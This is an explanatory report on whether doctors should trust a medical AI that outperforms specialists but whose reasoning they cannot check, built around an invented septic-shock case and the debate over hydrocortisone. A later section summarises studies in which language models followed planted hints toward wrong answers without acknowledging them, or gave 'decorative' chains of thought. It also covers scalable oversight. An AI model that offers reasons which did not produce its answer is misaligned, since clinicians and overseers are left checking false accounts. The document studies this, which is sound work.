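# Trusting a medical AI that outperforms specialists when they cannot check its reasoning

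## The scenario, and what superhuman and uncheckable mean

Medical artificial intelligence ranges from programs that flag a shadow on an X-ray to systems that take in a patient's whole record and recommend a treatment. Doctors can usually check the narrower tools by looking at the same image or blood test. A system that recommends treatment raises a harder problem when it is right more often than specialists but no specialist can follow how it reached its answer. Ignoring its advice may then lead to avoidable deaths across many patients, but following it means treating a particular patient on a recommendation their doctors cannot vouch for.

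### A disagreement in intensive care

In an invented case, a man of 62 is in intensive care with septic shock, in which a severe infection makes blood pressure collapse and organs begin to fail. He has had antibiotics and fluids, but he needs a rising dose of noradrenaline to maintain his blood pressure. The specialist in charge wants to add hydrocortisone, a corticosteroid that dampens inflammation and helps the blood vessels respond to noradrenaline. The hospital's AI system, trained on the records of several million patients, advises against the drug. It estimates his risk of dying within 30 days at 41 percent with hydrocortisone and 29 percent without. It also prints reasons: his blood is only mildly acidic, his lactate (a marker of tissues short of oxygen) has begun to fall, and a drug that suppresses immunity could let a second infection take hold.

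The specialist checks the reasons against the chart and finds every fact correct. She already knew them all but had weighed them differently, because the rising noradrenaline dose worried her more. Even if the developers gave her the whole calculation, she would be no closer to knowing whether the gap of 12 percentage points is real.

Competent specialists disagree about this drug. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the large randomised trials. In two of them, CORTICUS and ADRENAL, shock resolved faster on hydrocortisone but no fewer patients died. In a third, APROCCHSS, doctors gave sicker patients hydrocortisone with a second steroid, and fewer died. The 2026 guideline of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to standardise sepsis care, only suggests corticosteroids in septic shock. Its panel lowered the certainty of the evidence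 from moderate to low (UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching series from the University of Maryland).

The case also has a close real counterpart. *Causal deep learning to personalize medicine* (Jagesar, Smalbil and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on records from a Dutch intensive care unit. For each of 2,920 sepsis admissions, the network estimated the patient's risk of death within 28 days with and without early corticosteroids. It estimated that the drug would lower the risk by more than ten percentage points in 245 admissions and raise it by more than ten points in 577. The estimated difference was smaller in the other 2,098. The physicians' decisions often differed from those the estimates favored, and the researchers infer that doctors need to assess sepsis patients better. The data don't establish this, because the mismatch might equally mean that the network is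 wrong. Each patient either received the drug or did not, so the researchers could compare only one of the two estimates with what actually happened, a limit they state themselves.

### Predictors and language models

Two kinds of system could stand behind a recommendation like this one, and they learn from different things.

A predictor learns from recorded outcomes. In the simplest version, its developers choose a label, the recorded result the model must predict, such as death within 30 days. They then adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its output fits the label as closely as possible across the training records. Newer predictors learn from sequences of medical events instead of a single chosen label. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, which the records company Epic Systems built with Microsoft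 Research and the Yale School of Medicine. The team turned the records of 118 million patients into timelines containing 115 billion events in total (such as diagnoses, laboratory results, medication orders and the passing of time) and trained Comet to predict the next event. For a new patient, Comet generates many possible futures, event by event. If a stroke occurs in 8 percent of them, the estimated risk of stroke is 8 percent. Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models the team had trained for a single task. It did worse at predicting outcomes for patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team could not say why.

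A forecast of this sort describes what tends to happen under usual care. According to the review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), Comet and similar models generally do not explicitly represent how an intervention would change the patient's course. Jia and colleagues likewise distinguish predicting who is at risk from predicting whom steroids will help, since a patient at high risk of death will not necessarily respond to them. The Amsterdam network is an attempt at the harder task of predicting the effect of treatment. So is the model in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which learns a day-by-day dosing strategy from intensive-care records by scoring past decisions according to what followed them.

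Developers first train a large language model to continue passages from books, websites and articles, and then train it further to give answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Given a patient's notes and test results, it can write an assessment, a recommendation and an argument for that recommendation. It has learned what happens to patients largely from what people wrote about them. A rater who cannot tell whether an argument is true may still score it highly if it is fluent and well organised.

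Some developers combine the two. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) presents a model that takes in laboratory values, vital signs and clinical notes. Its developers trained it to summarize hospital stays and to predict events such as readmission within 30 days. The system in the invented case is of this mixed type. Its two percentages come from patterns in recorded outcomes, and a language model produces its sentences.

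### Why a specialist cannot check the reasoning

In this report, reasoning is uncheckable if a specialist cannot confirm or refute it step by step, even with enough time and full access to the case. Reasoning that a doctor is merely too rushed to check does not count. There can be three different causes.

One reason specialists cannot check the model's reasoning is its size. The largest version of Comet has a billion parameters, and a single forecast uses them repeatedly. A hospital could rerun the calculation and get the same percentages, but that would show only that the computer did the arithmetic correctly. Waxler and colleagues point out that clinicians can read the simulated futures one at a time, and they count this as a form of interpretability. Reading them does help catch absurd forecasts, but a simulated future in which the patient develops kidney failure on day four doesn't explain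 why the model predicts that for him.

Written reasons are short and in plain language, so they avoid the problem of size. But the language model generates them as further output, and there is no guarantee that the considerations they mention produced the recommendation. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output. Suppose the advice against hydrocortisone really came from a code for the ward, because patients there had done badly on steroids during years when the ward was short of nurses. The printed sentences about lactate and acidity could read exactly the same, and the specialist would then be checking reasons that had no effect on the advice.

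Now suppose both difficulties vanish, and the system reports truthfully, in one line, that patients whose sodium rises while their temperature falls during the first twelve hours die more often on hydrocortisone. The specialist understands the claim, but she has never met it before, no trial has tested it, and she could invent a physiological story for it or against it. She also has no accepted standard to check it against, since Jia and colleagues find that nobody has yet validated a cortisol test, a pattern of gene activity or a clinical trajectory for deciding who should get the drug. The Amsterdam network is a milder example. Age and lactate weighed heavily in its forecast of death, but acidity and body temperature carried more weight in its estimate of who benefits from steroids. Acidity is a familiar sign of severe illness, but it is much less clear why temperature should affect the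 benefit.

These obstacles need different remedies. Better tools for inspecting models could make their size less of a problem, and experiments on a model can show whether its stated reasons are faithful. Only new evidence from patients can confirm or refute an unfamiliar pattern, however well anyone understands the software.

### Better than whom, and at what

The claim that a system is "better than doctors" is also ambiguous, because a system that beats the average doctor may still lose to the best specialists. Such a system would be valuable in a small hospital with no intensive-care specialist on duty at night, but beating the average doctor settles little when the person who disagrees with the system is such a specialist. From here on, "superhuman" means better than the best relevant specialists at a stated task and by a stated measure. The task must be stated because a system may be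 superhuman at forecasting death and mediocre at choosing a drug. Comet's results don't show how it compares with average doctors or with the best specialists, because Waxler and colleagues measured it only against other statistical models.

A further claim is that more people survive, or recover with less damage, when their care follows the system's advice. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians to reading studies of this kind, discusses a 2025 model called OVISS, which recommends when to start vasopressin, another drug that supports blood pressure in septic shock. Its developers used the records of more than 14,000 patients, whom doctors had already treated in their own way, to project that the odds of death would have been about a fifth lower under the model's timing (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The evidence is weaker for corticosteroids, where Jia and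 colleagues report that no AI model has yet been shown in prospective use to improve the choice.

So the system in the invented case is more capable than anyone has demonstrated for this drug. This is deliberate, because the question of trust is easy to answer for a system that is no better than the specialist. Superiority shouldn't be assumed when judging real claims, and for each of the 2026 comparisons with physicians a reader has to ask which of these kinds of superiority the researchers measured.

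### How the question arose

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, posed a version of the problem in a 2021 post. Her example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. She suggested that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, because it had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies. In practice it tended to imitate a random internet user, because its training had rewarded plausible continuations of text. Cotra asked how people could get "the best health advice it can give" from a model that has more medical knowledge than they do, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

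She called such models narrowly superhuman, meaning that they are better than people at a particular task, or have the potential to be. Her standard was lower than the one set above, because the model could be compared with any sizeable group of people, such as the online workers whom developers pay to rate a model's answers, and did not have to outdo the best doctors.

Health advice suited her purpose because it can't be scored automatically. In the board game Go, the rules determine who won, so a program can train on wins and losses until it plays moves that champions could not reliably recognise as good. Advice to a sick person has to be judged by humans, and if a model surpasses its judges, they may mark it down for correct advice or reward it for advice that only looks good. Recorded deaths only partly solve this problem, since a record shows how a patient fared on the treatment he received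 but not how he would have fared on the alternative.

Cotra also saw the exercise as practice for supervising systems more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything. Researchers now call the methods for this scalable oversight. In the experiments she proposed, known as sandwiching, experts who know more than the model judge how well less expert people have supervised it. The dispute over hydrocortisone has no such expert. Cotra raised this kind of situation at the end of her post and said she was unsure how anyone would verify success in it. She hoped that methods that had worked for less capable supervisors would keep working once a model had surpassed the best supervisors.

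### What makes the decision high-stakes

An uncheckable system can do much more harm with a wrong answer about hydrocortisone than with a wrong film recommendation. The harm is also harder to undo, and the specialist has less time to decide.

Jagesar and colleagues put average 30-day survival after septic shock at only 60 to 70 percent, even in developed countries. Hydrocortisone can weaken the defences of a patient who is already seriously infected, but withholding it can prolong the shock that is depriving his organs of oxygen, so neither choice is a safe default while the argument continues. The specialist can change her decision the next day, but she cannot undo the spread of a second infection that the drug allowed, or the death of a patient who needed it.

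Time is short, but some parts of the treatment are more urgent than others. *Sepsis*, a 2026 review, gives the guideline's target for antimicrobial drugs in septic shock as ideally within one hour of recognition, and *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, from the same year, links delays in recognising and treating sepsis to worsening organ failure and more deaths. The one-hour target does not cover corticosteroids. The specialist may well have time to telephone a colleague about hydrocortisone, but she does not have time to commission the study that would be needed to resolve the disagreement.

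### The questions in order

The answers to ten questions determine whether a hospital may let such a system make decisions, or even give its opinion heavy weight against a specialist's. The questions build on one another, so there is little point in arguing over whether the system or the specialist should prevail before knowing whether the system is really better.

1. Does justified trust require reasoning that a specialist can check, or can a good enough record take its place?
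2. How far can anyone rely on the explanations that the system itself supplies?
3. What evidence would show that it is better than specialists, and at which task?
4. What did its developers train it to count as a good outcome, and for whom is that outcome good?
5. Can a system learn from past records which treatment works, when doctors chose those treatments for reasons of their own?
6. Who should prevail when the system and the specialist disagree?
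7. How would a hospital discover the system's errors once it is in use?
8. Can other AI systems check recommendations that people cannot?
9. Who may authorise its use, who answers for the harm it does, and what must the patient agree to?
10. Given all this, which decisions does the present evidence support handing to such a system?

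## Whether trust requires reasoning that a specialist can check

Philosophers and clinicians disagree about whether a doctor may act on advice from an AI whose reasoning nobody can check. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found no consensus, nor any movement towards one over time. Some hold that a good enough track record justifies relying on such an AI, while others hold that doctors owe their patients reasons, which a track record can't supply.

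### The case for proven reliability

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument that trust doesn't require reasoning a specialist can check in 2019. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and researchers still don't know why it works. Doctors also gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. In both cases, good evidence that the drug helped was enough. London thinks an opaque AI system should be treated the same way, provided researchers have measured its accuracy at the task in question. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, who oppose London in *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), take him to mean that explanation is unnecessary once someone has verified the system's accuracy.

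He also argues that a convincing explanation can do harm. Doctors who insisted on reasons could have found them for both radical mastectomy and beta-carotene. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene would reduce the risk of cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took it with a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often.

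London also doubts that the specialist's own reasoning is as transparent as it looks. In the invented case, she can say that the rising noradrenaline dose worried her, but she can't show that she gave it the right weight, and an equally qualified colleague might weigh it differently. Much of her judgement rests on associations built up over years, which nobody can inspect. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. A system's accuracy is at least easy to measure, and if it is higher than the specialist's, refusing to use the system leads to avoidable deaths.

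London limits this argument by saying that hospitals should use a system only for the specific task on which researchers have tested it, and he warns that patterns in records need not reflect causes. Researchers would therefore have to show that the invented system is reliable at choosing hydrocortisone, however accurately it forecasts death.

### Computational reliabilism

London says that accuracy matters most, but a hospital also needs to know what entitles it to expect accuracy from the next recommendation. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with a view they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism in general is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Applied to medical AI, it says that a doctor may believe a system's output if the system yields trustworthy results most of the time,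 even if she can't follow how. They take over a formal version from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

The inequality shows why reliability matters for the next patient, but it doesn't set how high the probability on the left must be before anyone relies on the system when a life is at risk. It also doesn't help a hospital tell a reliable system from one that has been right by luck. For that, Durán and Jongsma use four indicators of reliability and add a fifth.

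One indicator is verification and validation. Verification compares a program's output with known solutions. The hospital's engineers could enter made-up patients whose correct results they already know, and might discover that the software misreads lactate when a laboratory reports it in different units. Validation compares the output with real data. Forecasts of death are fairly easy to validate, because about 29 in every 100 patients with a forecast of 29 percent should die. The gap of 12 percentage points is harder to check against ordinary records, but the team could run the system on the records of a trial such as ADRENAL, which assigned hydrocortisone at random. Among the patients for whom the system would have advised against the drug, those who received it should have died more often than those who did not.

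Robustness analysis tests whether a result is an artefact of the model. London points out that training on the same data from different initial settings can produce different models. The developers of the invented system could therefore train it 20 times from different settings. If some versions favoured hydrocortisone for this man, the specialist would have good reason to discount the advice. If all 20 estimated the gap at about 12 points, she could rule out an accident of training, but not a bias in the records used to train them all.

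Durán and Jongsma also count a system's history of successful and unsuccessful implementations as evidence about its reliability. A record from one hospital may not apply at another. They cite Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment, whose reliability at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York differed from its reliability at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The specialist needs the system's record on steroid decisions in units like hers. Even that record may contain little evidence about what to do when she and the system disagree. If she and her colleagues had agreed with 930 of its last 1,000 recommendations, only the other 70 would bear directly on that question.

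The indicator that interests Durán and Jongsma most is expert knowledge, meaning the judgements of specialists who assess and approve the system. They wrote in 2021 that it had, for now, no equal in automated decision-making. Intensive-care specialists can confirm that the invented system uses sensible measurements and that death within 30 days is worth predicting. But they can't confirm its advice about this patient, because the specialist in charge rejects it and the system is assumed to be better than she is. Expert knowledge is therefore at its weakest as an indicator when the system is superhuman, and trust has to rest more on the other indicators.

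Durán and Jongsma add transparency as an indicator. For the invented system, this might be a second program that lists which entries in the record moved the estimate, and the list might show that the code for the ward accounted for most of the change. Durán and Jongsma think this can support trust but can't be its foundation, because the hospital would then need a reason to trust the second program. (The next section covers experiments on how good such explanations are.) They are not quite consistent about how much transparency matters. They say that reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable. They acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that several commentators worried about reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

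Even when a system is reliable enough that a doctor should believe its output, the doctor still has to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never develop the infection. Both groups believe the forecast but disagree about which risk is worth taking.

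### The doctor's duty to explain

Even if the invented system passed all these tests, Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, would still object to following its advice in the ordinary way. He argues that doctors can't treat patients effectively, or with respect for their dignity and autonomy, unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. Explanations can improve results, in his view, because they can help a patient accept an upsetting diagnosis, and patients whose doctors answer their questions are more likely to persevere with treatment. He adds that patients need explanations to make choices, since a patient who hears only that a computer prefers one option has little to weigh against their own priorities.

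The man with septic shock is probably too ill to ask questions, so his wife asks why he isn't getting a drug that many hospitals would give him. A specialist who has followed the system's advice can tell her the two percentages and describe the system's record, but can't say what about her husband makes the drug dangerous.

London's side can reply that patients often have to settle for this much, since psychiatrists can't explain why lithium works either. Durán and Jongsma think a doctor has to be able to explain what each option would mean for the patient, which they distinguish from explaining the algorithm. A trial that counted recoveries could settle Chan's worry about results, because fewer patients would recover if unexplained advice led them to abandon their treatment. The worry hardly applies to hydrocortisone in intensive care, where nurses give the drug.

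Chan answers the comparison with lithium well. A psychiatrist may not know how the drug works, but she knows she is prescribing it for her patient's unstable moods, and she can look up whom the trials enrolled and how many of them improved. With an opaque system, she wouldn't know whether her patient's age, for instance, had affected the recommendation at all. Blackman and Veerapen respond that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with trial participants. She would then know whether the system had learned from many men like him, but not which of his features had led it to recommend against the drug. So Chan is right that something is missing. How much that matters depends on whether the specialist's own weighting of those features, which she can state, is any good.

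He allows doctors to use opaque systems in two situations. They may use one as a "co-pilot", much like a spellchecker, if they can confirm its suggestions themselves. They may also use one for patients in desperate situations who have little to lose by giving up an explanation, if those patients consent and the case meets conditions like those for experimental therapies.

The invented patient fits neither of Chan's two exceptions well. His specialist can confirm from the trials that withholding hydrocortisone is defensible, but not that it is right for him. He is gravely ill, yet his doctors know what is wrong with him and have established treatments left to try. Chan expects that when a doctor can't confirm a system's advice, the published trials will concern some other illness. In this case the trials tested this drug for this illness, but they didn't settle which patients it helps. Much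 of a superhuman system's advice might be of this kind, and Chan's exceptions don't cover it.

### Relying on a system and trusting it

A different objection is that trust is the wrong attitude to take towards any machine. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley imagines a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her to do so again, but doesn't trust her in the way that a man in chronic pain trusts the family doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Hatherley draws on philosophical accounts in which trust involves believing either that the other person means well by you or takes your interests to heart, or that she ought to do what you are counting on her to do. An AI system has no motives, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a death, so Hatherley concludes that people can rely on such systems but can't trust them. He expects that doctors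 will be obliged to defer to systems that outperform them, and fears that patients will then lose a relationship that is valuable in itself and helps them get better.

Mainz (2023) argues in *Medical AI* that it hardly matters if a medical system can't be trusted, because people mostly want it to be accurate and consistent. He compares the complaint that it can't be trusted to complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love you back. In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reject the assumption that trust must be modelled on relationships between people.

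London's side can accept Hatherley's point that "trust" is the wrong word for relying on an AI. His objection that an AI has no goodwill applies just as well to a printed scoring chart that a nurse can add up by hand. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a system that specialists can check, though it does give a reason to keep a doctor who cares what happens to the patient and answers for the decision. She could do both while relying on an instrument she doesn't fully understand, as doctors already do with MRI scanners.

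### Reasons owed when care is scarce

The demand for reasons is stronger when giving one patient a treatment means withholding it from another. Suppose the unit has one free bed and two patients who need it, and the system ranks them by how much each would benefit. The family of the patient ranked second will want to know why. Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters a great deal to anyone who judges an allocation by its results, since better forecasts help direct beds and donated livers to the patients who would benefit most. But they argue that the procedure must also be fair, which requires it to be transparent, unbiased and accountable to the people it affects. They think an opaque ranking threatens all three.

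London replies that people can hold a system to account by testing it. A hospital can compare forecasts with outcomes in each group to check whether the ranking underestimates the benefit to women or to poorer patients, even if it doesn't know how the system produces the ranking. Human decisions don't set a high standard for openness. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors decide that further treatment would be futile, a decision that in intensive care often leads to the patient's death. They found that doctors often balance the many factors subjectively and opaquely, and sometimes tell patients that a treatment is futile when the real reason is its cost.

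This reply answers only part of the fairness argument. Accuracy tests can't show whether the ranking should aim to save the most lives or the most years of life, or whether it may take age into account. The hospital chose those rules and can state and defend them in public, even if the forecast they use is opaque. A family that loses the bed is entitled at least to that statement and defense. Rueda and colleagues also want an account of how the system reached its output, which nobody can give for an uncheckable system.

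### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The argument for reliability relies on a comparison with drugs like lithium, but AI systems differ from drugs in ways that affect what we can learn from a trial. A lithium tablet made today contains the same substance as the tablets in the old trials, whereas developers may update an AI system every few months, and the new version may give different advice to the same patient. A trial of last year's version is therefore evidence about this year's only to the extent that someone has shown the two behave alike.

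A model's performance also depends on the conditions in which it is used. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who argues that drug trial results usually carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. The author's example is a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but in a hospital in Thailand the lighting was so poor that it couldn't grade many of the images. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this shows a weakness in the model and its training data, which an explanation of its output would not have fixed. They seem to be right, because a trial at the hospital would have revealed the lighting problem, while an account of how the model reads a retina would not have.

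A trial of hydrocortisone tests one intervention, whereas a trial of the system tests a policy of following its advice, which may mean giving the drug to one patient and withholding it from the next. The policy could save lives overall and still be consistently wrong about, say, patients with liver failure. Drugs can also help on average but harm a minority, and researchers look for that minority by comparing groups of patients. They can do the same with a system, but it can go wrong in many more ways and a trial has a limited number of patients, so some groups will be too small to reveal anything.

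London is still right that good evidence that something works can justify using it before anyone knows why. His proposal to approve a system for a stated task, as regulators approve a drug for a stated use, also holds up. But the assumption that one set of trials settles the matter for decades doesn't carry over from drugs to AI systems. A hospital would have to tie the evidence to a particular version and a particular kind of patient, and keep renewing it.

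### What two citizens' juries preferred

Chan and Rueda and colleagues argue on behalf of patients, but researchers can also ask members of the public what they would want. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen from 451 applicants across the two cities to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. The organisers also tried to match public opinion on automation, and before the juries began, 23 of the 36 members were uncomfortable with handing more decisions entirely to machines. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing a side, and discussing the question among themselves.

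They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a decision in criminal justice. For each use, they chose among three systems. System A was less accurate than human experts but explained its decisions fully. System B matched the experts and gave partial explanations. System C was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanations.

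| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, the jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over an explanation. One wrote that the explanation came second because there would be no basis for treatment without an accurate diagnosis. Outside medicine, most of them gave up some accuracy for an explanation. Those who wanted explanations hoped they would help people learn from a decision and do better next time, and make bias easier for humans to spot and correct. A stroke patient gains little from knowing how the computer read the scan, unlike a rejected job applicant, who can use an explanation to improve her next application.

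The kidney vote is a problem for Rueda and colleagues' argument, because a donated kidney is the sort of scarce resource they have in mind. Still, 13 jurors thought it at least fairly important that a person receive an explanation in that case, compared with 10 for stroke. Some jurors also seem to have imagined themselves receiving the kidney, since one group compared the patient to a lottery winner who only needs to know that he has won, but someone passed over for a kidney might feel differently about needing an explanation.

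The vote totals are weaker support for London than they seem. The organisers told the jurors how accurate each system was, using figures picked to make the choice clear, whereas a real hospital has to find out whether its system is better than the experts. The jurors also did not have to decide what should happen when a specialist has examined the patient and thinks the system is wrong. Their votes showed that informed people may prefer a more accurate system to one that explains its decisions, once they are sure which is more accurate.

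### Conditions each side would accept

London would accept a system whose reasoning cannot be checked once a trial had shown that patients did better with it than with usual care. He would limit it to the task it was tested on and want hospitals to remeasure its accuracy as their patients and practice changed. Durán and Jongsma would also expect doctors to discuss the options and their risks with the patient, and want the system to rank several treatments instead of naming one.

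On the other side, Chan would accept advice that the doctor can confirm for herself, or any advice that offers hope to a patient who has few ordinary treatments left. Hatherley does not object to relying on AI as long as nobody mistakes reliance for trust and patients keep a doctor they can trust. Rueda and colleagues do not call for an outright ban on opaque systems for allocating scarce care, but they regard the lack of explanation as an unfairness that greater accuracy does not remove.

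The system's advice on hydrocortisone currently fails Chan's test, and it also fails London's because evidence from prospective use is still lacking. The two would disagree if a good trial showed that more patients survived when specialists followed the advice. Chan would still forbid specialists to follow it unless they could confirm it or the patient was desperate, and some patients would die as a result. Those deaths would be a serious harm to accept for the sake of an explanation, particularly when the patient is unconscious and his family mainly wants him to live. After such a trial, relying on the tested version would be reasonable for the kinds of patient the trial covered.

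## How far the system's own explanations can be relied on

A good trial could justify relying on the system without any account of its reasoning. But the hypothetical system also prints reasons, and the specialist will read them. Before giving them any weight, she needs to know whether they describe what actually produced the advice. The basic test is to change the factor named in the explanation, leave the rest of the record alone and run the system again. If the falling lactate is a real reason for withholding hydrocortisone, the advice to withhold it should weaken when someone enters a rising lactate instead.

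An explanation that passes describes the system correctly, but the system may still be wrong about the patient.

### Scores for each input

Many medical predictors come with a list of the patient's measurements and a number for how far each one raised or lowered the estimate. A common way to calculate these numbers is SHAP, which borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The program withholds all the inputs, usually by substituting values from other patients, and then restores them one at a time, noting how much the estimate moves. The movement depends on which inputs are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For n inputs, the score of input i is

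φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other inputs, and v(S) is the estimate when the program has only the inputs in S.

Suppose the invented system used just two inputs, the lactate and the code for the ward. It estimates that hydrocortisone adds 2 percentage points to the risk of death with neither input, 4 with the lactate alone, 9 with the ward code alone, and 12 with both. The lactate adds 2 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 2.5. The ward code adds 7 or 8, so its score is 7.5. The specialist would learn that the ward code, which is missing from the printed sentences, accounted for three quarters of the rise from 2 points to 12.

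An engineer could test the scores by replacing the ward code with another ward's and checking whether the gap shrinks. If it stayed at 12 points, the score might be wrong, or the system might be inferring the ward from other entries, such as the times at which its nurses record blood pressure. To rule that out, the engineer would have to change those entries too.

Even correct SHAP scores show only which inputs influenced a prediction, not what association the model has learned (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026, *Faithful or Just Plausible?*). A high score for the ward code might reflect a shortage of nurses, sicker patients or a difference in how the ward records deaths, and the specialist would respond differently to each.

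### Heat maps

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colors the parts of the picture that most affected the output. One way to make it is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel were slightly lighter or darker. If a program reports pneumonia on the septic patient's chest X-ray and the map highlights the lower left lung, someone can test the map by covering that area and running the program again. If the map is right, the estimated probability of pneumonia should fall more than when an equally large area elsewhere is covered.

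The map shows a location but doesn't explain why it matters. The highlighted area may contain a patch of infected lung, the edge of the heart and part of a feeding tube, and the colors don't distinguish between them. Altering the image can reveal more. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, combined generative AI with dermatologists' expertise to audit programs that tell melanomas from similar-looking moles. If a generative model alters a picture until a program's verdict changes, a dermatologist can compare the two versions and say whether the difference is in the mole or only in the lighting.

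### Written reasoning

A language model can explain itself in sentences, which are much easier to read than scores or colors. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Neither kind of text is a direct record of how the model calculated its answer.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put hints about the answer into questions and found that models used the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

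Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test in medicine, using 100 questions in the style of the US licensing examination. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered between 86 and 92 percent of them correctly. The researchers then added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned it in about half the cases, but the model still followed it.

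A line that openly states the answer is close to an instruction, so it isn't very surprising that the models complied. It is more worrying that they didn't acknowledge the line. Suppose a doctor at another hospital has written in the referral letter that this man shouldn't have steroids. The system might adopt that opinion but give the lactate and the acidity as its reasons. The specialist would then mistake the first doctor's opinion for an independent one.

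*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to this kind of test, which is that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. The letter might lead the system to look harder at the risk of a second infection, and the system might then really base its advice on that risk. The printed reasons would be true but incomplete. The specialist would still want to know about the letter, because she may have grounds to doubt the doctor who wrote it.

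How far a doctor can rely on the system's explanations also depends on whether she sees its intermediate reasoning or only its final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models in general, found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its intermediate reasoning but in none of its final answers. A hospital that showed its doctors only the final answer would hide the more informative text. These measurements are rough, because two ways of scoring the models' texts put overall faithfulness at 69.7 and 82.6 percent.

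Other experiments test whether the stated reasons affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the passage of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one passage at a time. The answer changed for only about 10 percent of the steps. They also report that blanking out a passage helped more often than it hurt, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to begin with. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adds that removing one step can't show whether the step was unnecessary or its content also appears elsewhere. If three entries in the chart show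 the lactate falling, blanking out one of them may change nothing even though the lactate matters.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered clinical details in questions, for example by changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9 percent of these edits left the answer unchanged and went unmentioned in the reasoning. When they changed a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, one model still reasoned about the acute illness.

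Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in nearly all of them, so keeping the same answer was usually not a mistake. A model might also have taken the new detail into account without mentioning it. Xu and colleagues therefore deleted and corrupted steps in the reasoning itself, and the typical model was just as accurate afterwards. The typical model was also about as accurate when asked to answer without reasoning.

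They call such reasoning decorative, which is a weaker criticism than calling it misleading. Text that didn't produce the answer can still be medically sound and help a doctor check the answer. The 11 models were also small by current standards, and they answered multiple-choice questions, many of which a model can answer by recalling a fact. Written steps may matter more when a system has to combine 40 changing measurements.

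The hospital can run the same kind of test on its own system, which produces its percentages and its written explanations separately. If engineers change the ward code and the gap drops from 12 points to 3, but the explanations are still about lactate and acidity, then the explanations are not faithful.

### Looking inside the model

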